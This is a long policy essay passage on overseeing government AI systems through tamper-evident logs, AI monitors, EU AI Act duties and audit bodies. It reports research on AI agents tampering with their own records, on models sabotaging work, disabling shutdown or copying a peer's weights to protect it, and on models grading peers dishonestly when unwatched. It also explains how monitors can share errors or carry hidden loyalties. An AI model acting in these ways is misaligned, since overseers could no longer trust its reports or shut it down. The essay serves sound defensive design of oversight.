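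The ministry should use a new key each day, so that custodians who open the log for 3 March do not also open it for the rest of the year. The custodians should also test their copies by opening a few randomly chosen entries each week and checking them against the saved roots. Otherwise, the ministry could encrypt nonsense and the custodians would learn of it only when an auditor needed the log.

### What hashes cannot prove

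Cryptography can show that an entry hasn't changed since somebody recorded it, but not that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything it did. If Horizon had stored its records in a Merkle tree, the tree would have preserved the false shortfalls too. Such a log might even have made things worse for subpostmasters, if a judge had taken proof that a figure was unaltered as proof that it was correct.

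It could have helped them in a narrower way. If each branch had signed its own transactions with a key Fujitsu didn't have, anything Fujitsu inserted would have lacked the branch's signature. Bates could also have compared a signed record of his transactions with the figures Horizon derived from them. The Post Office would still have had to disclose the bugs.

To find missing entries, an auditor can take payments from the central bank's records and check whether each one appears in the benefits AI's log, much as METR and Redwood did with messages and transcripts at OpenAI. If the log omits 3 per cent of payments, a random sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing payment. If it omits 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. If the bank will share the data, it is better to have a computer compare every payment.

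Court filings offer another check. When the tax office defends an inspection in court, it has to state when and why it chose the business. A clerk could require the log entry's number and a proof that the entry is in the tree. If the reasons in the log differ from those in the filing, the judge can ask why. This covers only disputes that reach court, but an official tempted to leave out an entry can't know in advance which ones will.

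A legislature could go further and copy the rule that made Certificate Transparency work. Browsers reject certificates that come without a log operator's promise to record them, so certificate authorities have to log them if they want customers. The payments office could refuse to stop anyone's benefit unless the order came with proof that the benefits AI had logged it. An unlogged refusal of benefits could also have no legal effect.

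Such a rule works when the AI needs somebody else to carry out its decision. It doesn't cover a search of a journalist's records that stays within the ministry, or a decision to move a builder down the list for permits. An investigator might find the search in the database's log, if another office runs the database. Nobody outside the ministry has a record of the inspections the AI decided not to make, so the auditor would have to examine the software itself.

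### Who holds the logs under the EU's AI Act

The logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in welfare and policing. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 gives detailed requirements mainly for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

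Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, such as a ministry. A ministry that runs the AI on its own computers will normally hold the log, but if it rents the AI as an online service, the vendor may hold most of it. Regulators can demand access, but none of these articles requires a second custodian, hashes or any proof that the log is complete.

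Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months would be far too short for a system like the Dutch tax authority's self-learning model, which was in use for seven years. A national law could set a longer period for government systems and require ministries to send roots to outside custodians. Both measures would fit the Act's general aim of traceability.

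### Proving which AI produced an entry

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by Frankle, Park and colleagues, applies such methods to secret electronic surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies would each post cryptographic commitments on a public ledger. A commitment hides the order but lets its author prove later what it said. The participants could also publish joint statistics without revealing individual cases. A surveillance court could use the system to show how many searches it had approved, though any search that nobody reported would still be missing from the record.

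AI agents may tamper with their own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026. The recorder should therefore be outside the agent's reach, for example in the gateway that passes its requests to databases and payment systems. The gateway can hash and sign each request before passing it on, and the receiving system can sign a receipt. The agent could still write a misleading explanation, but it could not easily alter the record of what it requested.

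A log entry may also name the wrong model. A ministry could have an approved model assessed, run a different one and log the decisions under the approved model's name. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this. The method stores a fingerprint of the numbers the model computes as it writes, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker who has the same model and input can repeat the calculation and compare the results. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even when the checker used different hardware.

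An auditor could use this to recheck a random sample of a governing AI's decisions. She would need the model itself, which a company like OpenAI would be reluctant to hand over. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They run tests on a model inside a sealed part of a computer's hardware, which signs a statement of what software ran there, so neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. The auditor must still trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such sealed areas.

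## AI monitors built by independent developers: what experiments show

Five custodians can preserve a log perfectly without anyone reading it. If a governing AI takes a million actions a day, a person who checks one entry a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so reading everything would take more than 2,000 people. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports prices for using language models to classify short summaries of terrorist attacks. At those prices, classifying a million entries would cost between about $18 and $139. Real log entries can include a whole application form, so the bill might be a hundred times larger, but that would still be much less than the wages of 2,000 people.

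### From log entry to human decision

Suppose an audit office runs an AI monitor on the tax AI's log. The monitor receives each new entry together with the authoritarian-conduct criteria and perhaps the entries that led up to it. If it finds a possible violation, it names the criterion, quotes the relevant words and estimates how likely a violation is. A human reader starts with the most likely violations, asks the tax office for any missing documents, and either closes the case or passes it to somebody with the authority to judge it. The audit office should also keep the monitor's answers on the entries it didn't flag, because an auditor may later want to know why it didn't flag them.

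A human reader can work down a list from the most likely case only if the model's probabilities are meaningful, and some models' are not. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna which of two political parties was further to the right, 74 per cent of its probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99. A reader with a list like that would face hundreds of cases with nearly the same score. Only 18 per cent of probabilities were that extreme for JEV, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers and gives a probability for each, and only 16 per cent for the freely downloadable Qwen3.8-27B.

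A monitor that reads entries one at a time would miss unequal enforcement, as in the baker's case, so the office would also need ordinary statistical software to compare inspection rates. A language model could help by grouping similar businesses, so that the software compares bakers with other bakers.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that ten of the million daily actions are violations, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else. Even at those rates, it would produce 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them would keep 21 people busy for a full working day. Reviewers who had found nothing in a hundred alarms would probably start closing them after a few seconds, like officials who approve whatever the software recommends.

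The audit office could add a second monitor with the same error rates and send a case to a human only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the second also flags 90 per cent of the 9 true alarms and 0.1 per cent of the 1,000 false ones. That leaves about 8 true alarms and 1 false one, which one person could check in an hour and a half. But if the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain, and checking the cases still takes 11 people.

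The same thing happens with missed violations. An office more concerned about misses could send a case to a human when either monitor flags it. Two independent monitors would then both miss 1 per cent of violations, or one every ten days. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's misses, they would both miss five times as many, or one every two days.

| Rule for sending a case to a human | Errors | Violations caught per day | False alarms per day |
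|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag it | Independent | 8.1 | 1 |
| Both monitors flag it | Half repeated | 8.5 | 500 |
| Either monitor flags it | Independent | 9.9 | 2,000 |
| Either monitor flags it | Half repeated | 9.5 | 1,500 |

(Repeated errors slightly raise the number caught when both must agree, because monitors that miss the same violations also catch the same ones.)

Both monitors could also miss every violation of one kind, such as a change to the order of the inspectors' work list, even if the average detection rate is 90 per cent.

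Before relying on the monitors, an audit office could measure how often each one misses violations and how often both miss the same ones. The office could write 200 realistic entries that each contain a violation and give them to both monitors. Each should miss about 20. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 2 of the same entries. If they miss 10 of the same entries, the second monitor fails to catch half of the violations that the first one misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged entries would hardly help, since only about one in a million contains a missed violation.

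### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share errors much more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In one set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set, covering 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

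Buying the monitor from another company reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In the 71-model set, two models from the same company shared errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. More accurate models shared more of their errors, whichever companies made them, and this effect was bigger. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

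The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error, but the models' rankings clearly weren't independent of each other.

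Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what shared errors do to a model that judges other models. They started from a standard measure of similarity:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent monitors that are each right about 90 per cent of planted violations would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them. If the second repeats half of the first one's misses, they agree on 90 per cent, and k = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Models whose errors are independent score 0, and models that err on the same cases score 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take each model's confidence into account.

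In one experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for the judged models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent to 41 per cent).

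Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate weaker models because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. In government, the tax AI might misread a court ruling and conclude that it could keep using a forbidden selection rule. A monitor that misread the ruling in the same way would see no violation.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers excluded pairs from the same developer. They note that this is a correlation, not proof of a cause, and that they had to rely on multiple-choice questions. Such questions have right answers, but sensible people can disagree about whether a ministry's late reply to parliament amounts to obstruction. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. The trend suggests that today's models make even more similar mistakes,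 but an audit office should test the two it plans to use rather than assume this.

### Models that judge themselves and their relatives

The cheapest way to monitor the tax AI would be to ask it after each action whether it had done anything wrong. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of arrangement with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They presented the same action either as something the model had done earlier in the conversation or as a new case that a user wanted checked. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it was their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a harmful instruction planted in the files if the code was their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak was presented as a new case, but 0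 when it had just leaked the document itself.

Telling a model that it had written something made little difference to its monitoring. Models monitored an action less well when it appeared in the conversation as their own, especially when they had actually just produced it. A supplier that tests self-monitoring on ready-made examples will therefore overestimate how well it works. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help.

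These results are a good argument for using a separate monitor, but not yet for having a different developer build it, because a second copy of the same model that reads the log in a fresh conversation would avoid most of this bias. The second copy would still miss the same kinds of problems as the first, and it might favour models related to it.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to answers from their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured its own answers, while GPT-4o favoured its own only slightly. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model's answers. Because bias varies between models, an audit office can't assume that an AI monitor has a particular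 bias.

An AI judge's preference for answers from its own model family can be justified if those answers are better, but it can also come from familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking the preference to how predictable a judge finds a text, and checks for this by recording the probability each judge assigns to an answer's wording. If familiarity is the cause, the part of an action log most likely to bias a monitor from the same family would be the reasons the AI wrote in its own style. An office could test for this by having the monitor judge the instructions, tool calls and effects first, then adding the reasons to see whether its verdict changes.

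### Reporting another AI or protecting it

A court might switch off the governing AI after a confirmed violation, and some models act to prevent another model's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from a group led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested eight leading models on tasks that would end in another AI's shutdown. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with this peer but never asked it to protect the peer. All eight models protected the peer at least some of the time. They deliberately introduced errors into their work, disabled the shutdown or tried to copy the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

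The highest rate was 99 per cent. The models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected some they had recognised as uncooperative.

One task resembled monitoring. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), which considers the implications for AI systems that analyse democratic debate, describes how models inflated a peer's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. According to Fortune (2026), some models graded a peer accurately when they believed humans were watching but altered the scores when they believed nobody was.

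The researchers don't know why the models behave like this. They suggested to Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents. In that case, a monitor might also be lenient with an official who would lose her job if it flagged a problem.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models, in seven settings, acted as if another model's welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard for other models, for example by supporting one that expressed distress. Both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for others. Cassel and colleagues point out that they measured behaviour and can't tell whether concern for the other model caused it. Their result is still a reason not to have a Claude model monitor a ministry's Claude model.

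The people who run a monitor can make it less likely to protect another AI by withholding the name of the model that acted and what will happen if the monitor raises a flag. The monitor needs only the log entry and the criteria. The office could also test for protectiveness by giving the monitor the 200 planted violations twice, once with a note that a flag would lead to the other AI's shutdown. If the monitor flags 180 violations without the note and 120 with it, the office should find a different monitor.

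A governing AI might also report wrongdoing itself. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle. Under the definition it borrows, a whistleblower has privileged access to an organisation's information and, without being obliged to, discloses wrongdoing to an outside body that could put it right. An AI monitor that sends flags to an audit office doesn't qualify, because reporting is its job. The tax AI would qualify if it told parliament, unasked, that the minister had ordered it to target donors.

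The AI system would receive such an order before any monitor saw it. But if it handled a million instructions a day and wrongly reported 0.1 per cent of them to parliament, it would make 1,000 baseless accusations daily, so its reports would need the same checks as a monitor's flags.

### How well models judge democracy

The closest tests of political judgment use V-Dem's expert ratings. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) gave two models the name of each of 171 countries, the year 2023, and V-Dem's questions and answer scales for 54 indicators. The models couldn't have memorised the ratings, because V-Dem published them after the models' training data ended.

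The democracy ratings given by OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.64 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.50 for Meta's Llama-3.1. Both models therefore ranked countries in roughly the same order as the experts, but GPT-4o rated about 80 per cent of countries as less democratic than the experts did, while Llama rated 97 per cent as more democratic. A minister who could choose the monitor could therefore get a more favourable rating by picking Llama.

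Both models matched the experts closely on countries where the experts agreed. They differed most from the experts where the experts disagreed, which was mostly in poorer and less democratic countries. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the typical difference to about 0.1 of a point on the indicators' scales, because one model tended to rate countries too low and the other too high. Averaging two models that both rated countries too high would not have corrected the error, so, as Weidmann and colleagues note, this method only works if somebody measures each model's slant beforehand.

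Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. JEV reached 0.68, GPT-6 Luna 0.63 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.59, so none did much better than GPT-4o. Luna is a low-cost model, and a stronger one might do better. The published ratings may have been in these models' training data, which would inflate their scores. All the models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. This is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to detect changes in a government's behavior.

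Models can do badly even when they are given the evidence, as they would be when reading a log, instead of having to rate a whole country from memory. In another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, models had to pick out the BBC news articles about conflict, given only the category's name. Qwen found 6 of the 53 conflict articles. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Qwen scored 0.18 and JEV 0.32. An older model trained specially for texts about conflict scored 0.68.

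"Disables a check on power" is a vaguer category than "conflict", so a monitor given only the criterion's name could miss many cases. An audit office would need several thousand log entries that people had already judged. Former judges, officials and political scientists could label them, working separately so that the office could measure how often they agreed. The entries should come from periods when different parties were in power. If experts with different political views can't agree on how to apply a criterion, the monitor's answers won't resolve their disagreement.

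### Common suppliers, a common customer and hidden loyalties

Two monitors with different owners can still run on the same model, and so can a monitor and the system it checks. If an Albanian firm sold a monitor that used the same OpenAI models as Diella, a faulty update could affect both on the same day. The contract for a monitor should therefore require the supplier to disclose which model it uses and to announce any change.

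Similar training data can have the same effect even when the developers have no business link. If most of what two models learned about a country came from newspapers friendly to its government, both might treat harassment of the opposition as ordinary law enforcement.

The government itself may cause several monitors to fail together. Suppose a company earns $2 million a year for monitoring the tax AI and $400 million from the same government's army, schools and hospitals. It has the same conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had with Enron, on a larger scale. If every company capable of building a good monitor also sells AI to the state, hiring a second one adds less independence than it seems to, because both have a reason to please the same customer even if nobody threatens them.

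Somebody could also give a monitor a hidden loyalty, a danger that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes for AI systems in general. The monitor would work normally except when a violation benefited a particular person, such as a minister, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the loyalty. If 1 per cent of the test violations benefited the minister, a monitor that flagged none of those and caught 90 per cent of the rest would score 89.1 per cent overall. That is 0.9 percentage points lower than if it caught 90 per cent of all violations, a difference probably too small to prompt an investigation.

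A better test changes only who benefits. An auditor could take 500 entries with violations and make two copies of each, one in which the minister gains and one in which an opposition leader does. If the monitor flags 450 of one set and 50 of the other, its flags depend on who benefits. The test can still miss a loyalty that depends on something the auditor didn't think to vary, such as a code word in the instruction.

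A second monitor from another developer protects better against hidden loyalties than against shared mistakes, because hidden loyalties don't arise in two companies by chance. Somebody would have to corrupt both companies or a supplier they share. Whoever operates the monitor can also introduce a hidden loyalty after delivery by writing an exception into its instructions. Custodians could therefore store a cryptographic fingerprint of the monitor's model and instructions with the log's fingerprints, so that an auditor could prove that the monitor in use was the one the office had tested.

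### What a rival company would report

A competing developer hired to monitor the tax AI might win the contract if the AI's own developer lost it over a violation. This gives the competitor a reason to look hard for violations, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

The incentive changes if the companies monitor each other. Suppose company A runs the tax AI and company B monitors it, while B runs the benefits AI and A monitors that. Each can hurt the other, so both may prefer to report minor faults and overlook serious ones. They don't need a secret agreement, since each can see how the other behaves. Both may also fear that a scandal would make parliament stricter with the whole industry.

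Even a rival developer that is eager to report a tax AI's violations may not report those the minister wanted. The rival gains when the tax AI's developer is to blame. But if the AI did exactly what the minister wanted, a report would embarrass the minister, who may decide which company gets the next contract.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) discusses similar problems among AI agents that compete in a market. It proposes paying an agent a bounty for flagging another agent's misconduct if an overseer confirms the flag. It also proposes "shadow agents", which watch the other agents but don't compete with them. The corporate equivalent of a shadow agent would be a developer barred from bidding for the ministry's other contracts.

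A bounty for companies would have to penalise false alarms, or the companies would flag everything. Suppose a developer earns $1,000 for each violation its monitor flags that is confirmed, and loses $5 for each false alarm. The monitor in the earlier example would earn its developer $9,000 a day in bounties and cost it $5,000 in penalties. A monitor with twice as many false alarms would lose its developer $1,000 a day overall, so the developer would try to improve it. Someone other than the ministry would have to confirm the flags, since the ministry could bankrupt the developer by rejecting them.

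### Monitors that a legislature or an audit office owns

A public body that owns its monitor avoids many of these conflicts. It runs the model on its own computers, writes the instructions, sets the threshold for a flag and decides when to change versions. It also keeps the log on its premises, and a supplier can't withdraw the service during an inquiry that annoys the government.

Building a monitor independently no longer requires a huge budget. Denney and DiGiuseppe say that many researchers could run Qwen3.8-27B on a local machine, and on the V-Dem ratings it came within 0.04 of GPT-6 Luna. An audit office could train such a model further on its labelled log entries, as the researchers did with their conflict model. But a downloadable model could still have a hidden loyalty. Its developer may not have published the training data, and nobody can find such a loyalty just by inspecting the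 billions of numbers that make up the model, so the office would have to run the same tests as on a commercial model.

The head of the office that owns the monitor could quietly weaken it by raising its threshold. This would hide violations, but it would also reduce false alarms and save staff time, which is a legitimate reason to do it. The office should therefore record every threshold change and publish how many planted violations the monitor caught before and after. If a legislature owns the monitor, the majority party could weaken it in the same way. The opposition could then have the right to run its own monitor on the same entries, with results that don't identify anyone.

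*Open Watchbot Transparency*, a draft proposal, calls for the public to build "watchbots", AI agents that audit other AI systems against ethical or legal standards. Anyone could see the watchbots' design and contribute to it, but the projects would have to be independent of the organisations they audit. Companies would let the watchbots inspect their systems constantly and report the results publicly.

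An open design would especially suit the authoritarian-conduct criteria. Anyone could read the exact instructions before a case arose, so a government could not easily claim that the criteria had been invented to harm it. Universities in several countries could test the monitor, and the opposition could run it on the planted entries and see whether it got the same answers as the audit office.

The scheme is weak because joining is voluntary and it has no legal authority. The draft presents this as an advantage, because companies could start before legislatures passed any laws. That may be an advantage for a company that wants its customers to trust it. But a minister who uses an AI against his opponents would not join, so an open monitor would have no log to read.

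An audit office with a legal right to the log could check it first with an open monitor and then with a commercial one from a developer with no other government business. The office would still need people to decide every case the monitors sent it. Even if the monitors' errors were independent and both had to agree, there would be about nine cases a day, or more than 3,000 a year.

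## How the monitoring bodies compare, and the access and powers they need

An audit office with a good AI monitor still has to obtain the log, survive a hostile government and get someone to act on its findings. None of the bodies in the cases so far could do all of this alone. The table describes the American inspectors general and audit office, and the usual arrangements for the other bodies.

| Body | Appointment and dismissal | Funding | Access | Speed | Technical skill | Power to order | Main route of capture |
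|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | President appoints and can dismiss | Congress | Nearly all the department's records, by law | Months | Good at auditing, uneven on AI | None | Dismissal and a loyal successor |
| Ombudsman | Usually parliament; in Australia, the government | State budget | Files it asks for | Months to years | Used to single cases | None | False or incomplete answers |
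| Legislative committee | Voters elect members; the majority usually picks the chair | Legislature | Subpoena, slow to enforce | Months to years | Small staff | None alone; the legislature can cut off money | Party loyalty |
| Court | Judges are hard to dismiss | State budget | Can order disclosure, but must know what to ask for | Days in an emergency, otherwise years | Little without experts | Binding orders | Reliance on the agency's account |
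| State audit office | President nominates for 15 years; Congress can remove | Congress | Broad legal right | Months to years | Strongest of the public bodies | None | A partisan head, budget cuts |
| Private reviewer | Whoever hires it | Client or donors | What the client allows | Weeks | High | None | Hope of another invitation |
| AI monitor | Its operator chooses and replaces it | Operator | Whatever log it receives | Minutes | Reads everything, but may share errors with other models | None | Supplier's interests, a changed threshold |
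| Custodian | Depends on the host institution | Host institution | Fingerprints or an encrypted copy | Minutes | Little needed | Can refuse to sign or decrypt | One official who can replace several custodians |

Nearly all these bodies depend on the monitored agency for information. The Senate's staff, Australia's ombudsman and the surveillance court's judges all had a right to ask questions, but worked for months or years from incomplete records or false answers.

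Most of the bodies are also limited to giving advice. The Contrarian's *Congress Can’t Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog* reports that the White House has ignored the GAO's findings on withheld spending, arguing that a legislative-branch agency cannot bind it. After one finding in May 2025, budget director Russell Vought called the findings "non-events with no consequence", according to Talking Points Memo's *Republican Attacks On GAO Escalate After Office Condemns DOGE Cuts*.

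The bodies differ more in how a government can disable them. An email was enough to remove the inspectors general, while Australian officials misled the ombudsman but left him in his post. A committee can lose interest after an election.

Weakening an audit office usually takes longer. The GAO kept roughly the same budget in 2026, but almost 200 employees left. Its acting head told Congress that its information technology group was "particularly hard hit", according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. When the GAO's top job, a 15-year post, opened up, Democrats on the selection panel said Republicans had given them less than 24 hours to suggest candidates (Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally*).

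Even the 15-year term may protect its holder less than it seems to. Budget analyst Bobby Kogan points out in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) that Democrats could remove the current nominee in 2029 if they held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

### An AI that favours the government's towns

Suppose a ministry uses an AI to decide which businesses to inspect for safety. It makes 40,000 decisions in a year, half about businesses in towns with opposition mayors and half about businesses in towns run by the governing party. In January it selects 6 per cent of businesses in both groups. The rate in opposition towns then rises by about half a percentage point a month, reaching 12 per cent in December, while the rate in the other towns stays at 6 per cent. Over the year, the AI selects 9 per cent of businesses in opposition towns (1,800) and 6 per cent in the other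 towns (1,200).

Few people outside the ministry would notice. A business owner knows only about her own inspection. If a town with 1,000 businesses got 90 inspections instead of 60, its mayor might hear some grumbling and pass it on to an opposition member of the legislative committee. If people complained at the Robodebt rate of about one in 500, the ombudsman would get four complaints from the opposition towns and two from the others. No court would examine the inspections until somebody sued, and private reviewers wouldn't do so until a client hired them. An AI monitor that read entries one at a time would probably find a plausible reason in each and miss the pattern.

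A monthly count would reveal the pattern much sooner. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proposes that American agencies report each month how often their automated systems approve benefits or select people for audit, with separate figures for different groups. If the ministry's report separated towns by the mayor's party, May's figures would be about 8 per cent and 6 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one month in 70. By July, the probability of chance alone producing the gap would be less than one in 2,000.

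An inspector general or an audit office could make the same count without waiting for the ministry to publish anything. But someone there would have to think of sorting businesses by the mayor's party and be willing to do it.

### Testing the ministry's explanation

By the end of the year, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for a gap of 3 percentage points. If each decision were independent, the gap would be more than 11 times the difference chance typically produces. But decisions about businesses in the same town are not independent, because the businesses share inspectors, old buildings and local trades, so the auditor should compare whole towns. With 20 towns in each group, and rates that normally vary by about 2 points between towns, the gap would still be more than four times the difference chance typically produces.

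The ministry might say that the opposition towns simply have more businesses with past safety violations. The auditor can check this by comparing businesses with similar records. Both patterns below produce the same overall rates.

| Pattern | Towns | Businesses with a past violation | Inspection rate for those | Inspection rate for the rest | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different records | Opposition | 50% | 15% | 3% | 9% |
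| Different records | Government | 25% | 15% | 3% | 6% |
| Different treatment | Opposition | 25% | 22.5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Different treatment | Government | 25% | 15% | 3% | 6% |

If differences in the businesses' records explain the whole gap, as the ministry says, then the AI treats similar businesses alike. But if the AI is treating businesses differently based on where they are, a business in an opposition town is one and a half times as likely to be inspected as one with the same record elsewhere.

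The ministry would also have to explain why the rates were equal in January. If the opposition towns had always had twice as many violators, the gap should have existed from the start. Either their records got worse during the year or somebody changed how much a past violation counts. The log of changes to the software should show which happened, and custodians outside the ministry can confirm that nobody has since rewritten January's entries to make the gap look older than it is.

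Past violations are also a tricky measure, because more inspections uncover more violations, much as more patrols can inflate the crime figures that a police system learns from. The auditor should therefore use violations from before January or have inspectors visit a few hundred businesses chosen at random.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that human experts recheck a share of an AI's cases without seeing its recommendations. Here, experienced inspectors could read 2,000 files from each group of towns, with names and addresses removed, and choose which businesses they would visit. If they choose about 180 from the opposition towns and 120 from the others, the files support the AI's pattern. If they choose 120 from each, the AI is responding to something other than safety. The auditor could also give the AI the same file twice, changing only the town, to see whether its answer changes.

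An audit office could do all of this if it had the log and access to the model, and it could hire private reviewers to help examine the model. Finding out whether the minister wanted the result would take emails and interviews. An inspector general is well placed to get those, and so is a committee that can question officials under oath. A prosecutor could seize the emails, but only on suspicion of a crime.

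### Stopping the inspections

If the AI's behavior had drifted without anyone intending it, a letter from the inspector general or the ombudsman would probably be enough, since the minister would be embarrassed and have the software fixed. If the minister had ordered the change, the same letter would achieve little. The committee could hold a hearing, but it would need a majority in the legislature to cut off the AI's funding. The audit office could publish its figures, but only a judge could order the ministry to stop.

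The judge could act only if somebody brought a case, and that person would need evidence. American courts make it hard to get for people who say the government has singled them out. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who accuse prosecutors of racial bias must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people of another race before the government has to hand over its files. A restaurant owner who challenged an inspection might face a similar test. She could use the audit office's table to meet it, but her own file would not be enough.

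The judge could make a mild order that returns the ministry to January's version of the AI until the case is over, so safety inspections would continue. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, favours such targeted orders because cancelling every decision an AI has made can hurt people the fault never affected.

The case could still take years. The March 2026 Persuasion essay *Unbalanced Powers* compares the courts' effect on President Trump in some areas to a roller coaster's slow brake. An early order to restore the old version matters because the opposition towns might otherwise face another election before the court rules.

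### What the law should give the monitors

To follow such a case from the first count to the judge's order, the monitors would need the law to give them six things, though no single body needs all six.

- Direct delivery of the log. The AI's software should send every entry to the monitor's own computers as it is made, and fingerprints of the entries to outside custodians. The monitor could then make the May count without telling the ministry what it was looking for.
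- A right to question staff and test the model. This should cover the supplier's engineers as well as officials, and let the monitor run invented cases through the version in use. The ministry has to put these rights into its contract with the supplier, which might otherwise refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.
- Protected funding and tenure. The legislature could set the budget for several years at a time and allow dismissal only for stated reasons, after notice, with the monitor keeping her access until she leaves. The budget should protect the data specialists' jobs as well as hers.
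- A duty of candour. Officials should have to volunteer what the monitor would not know to ask for, such as unfavourable legal advice, a change to the selection rule or a mistake in an earlier answer. An official who knowingly misleads her should face a personal penalty.
- A right to publish. As with private reviewers, the law should fix in advance what the ministry may redact.
- A route to a binding order. The ministry should have perhaps 30 days to accept a finding or dispute it. After that, the monitor or anyone the AI has affected could go to a judge.

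Direct delivery poses a privacy risk because it creates another copy of the state's records of its dealings with citizens, which somebody could steal or misuse. Cohen and colleagues would let investigators see who had used citizens' data and for what purpose, but not the data itself. That restriction would barely hinder investigators in the inspection case, since counting inspections by town doesn't require anybody's name.

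It would make the baker's case much harder, because the auditor had to know which business owners gave money to which party. A national statistics office could do the matching instead. It would receive the list of donors from the electoral commission and the log from the tax office. It would then send the auditor only four totals: how many donors' businesses were inspected and how many were not, and the same two counts for other businesses. Statisticians already link sensitive records in this way. The office should delete the matched file afterwards and withhold any total small enough to identify someone.

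A government that controlled the statistics office could still keep the matched file, so the law could require several custodians to approve each match. Banning all matching instead would protect a minister who was targeting donors.

### Independence and authority in the United States

American law makes it difficult to give one monitor all these powers. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the head of an executive agency that issues binding orders. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. However, the *Slaughter* majority wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", but may not "foist" them on the president, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

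Congress could therefore have one body make the findings and another issue the orders. An audit office that works for Congress would read the log, test the explanation and publish the result. An owner who had been inspected unfairly would then use the report in a lawsuit, and a judge with life tenure would decide the case. The president could not dismiss the auditors or the judge. The audit office would not be carrying out the law, because the owner would bring the case and the judge would issue the order.

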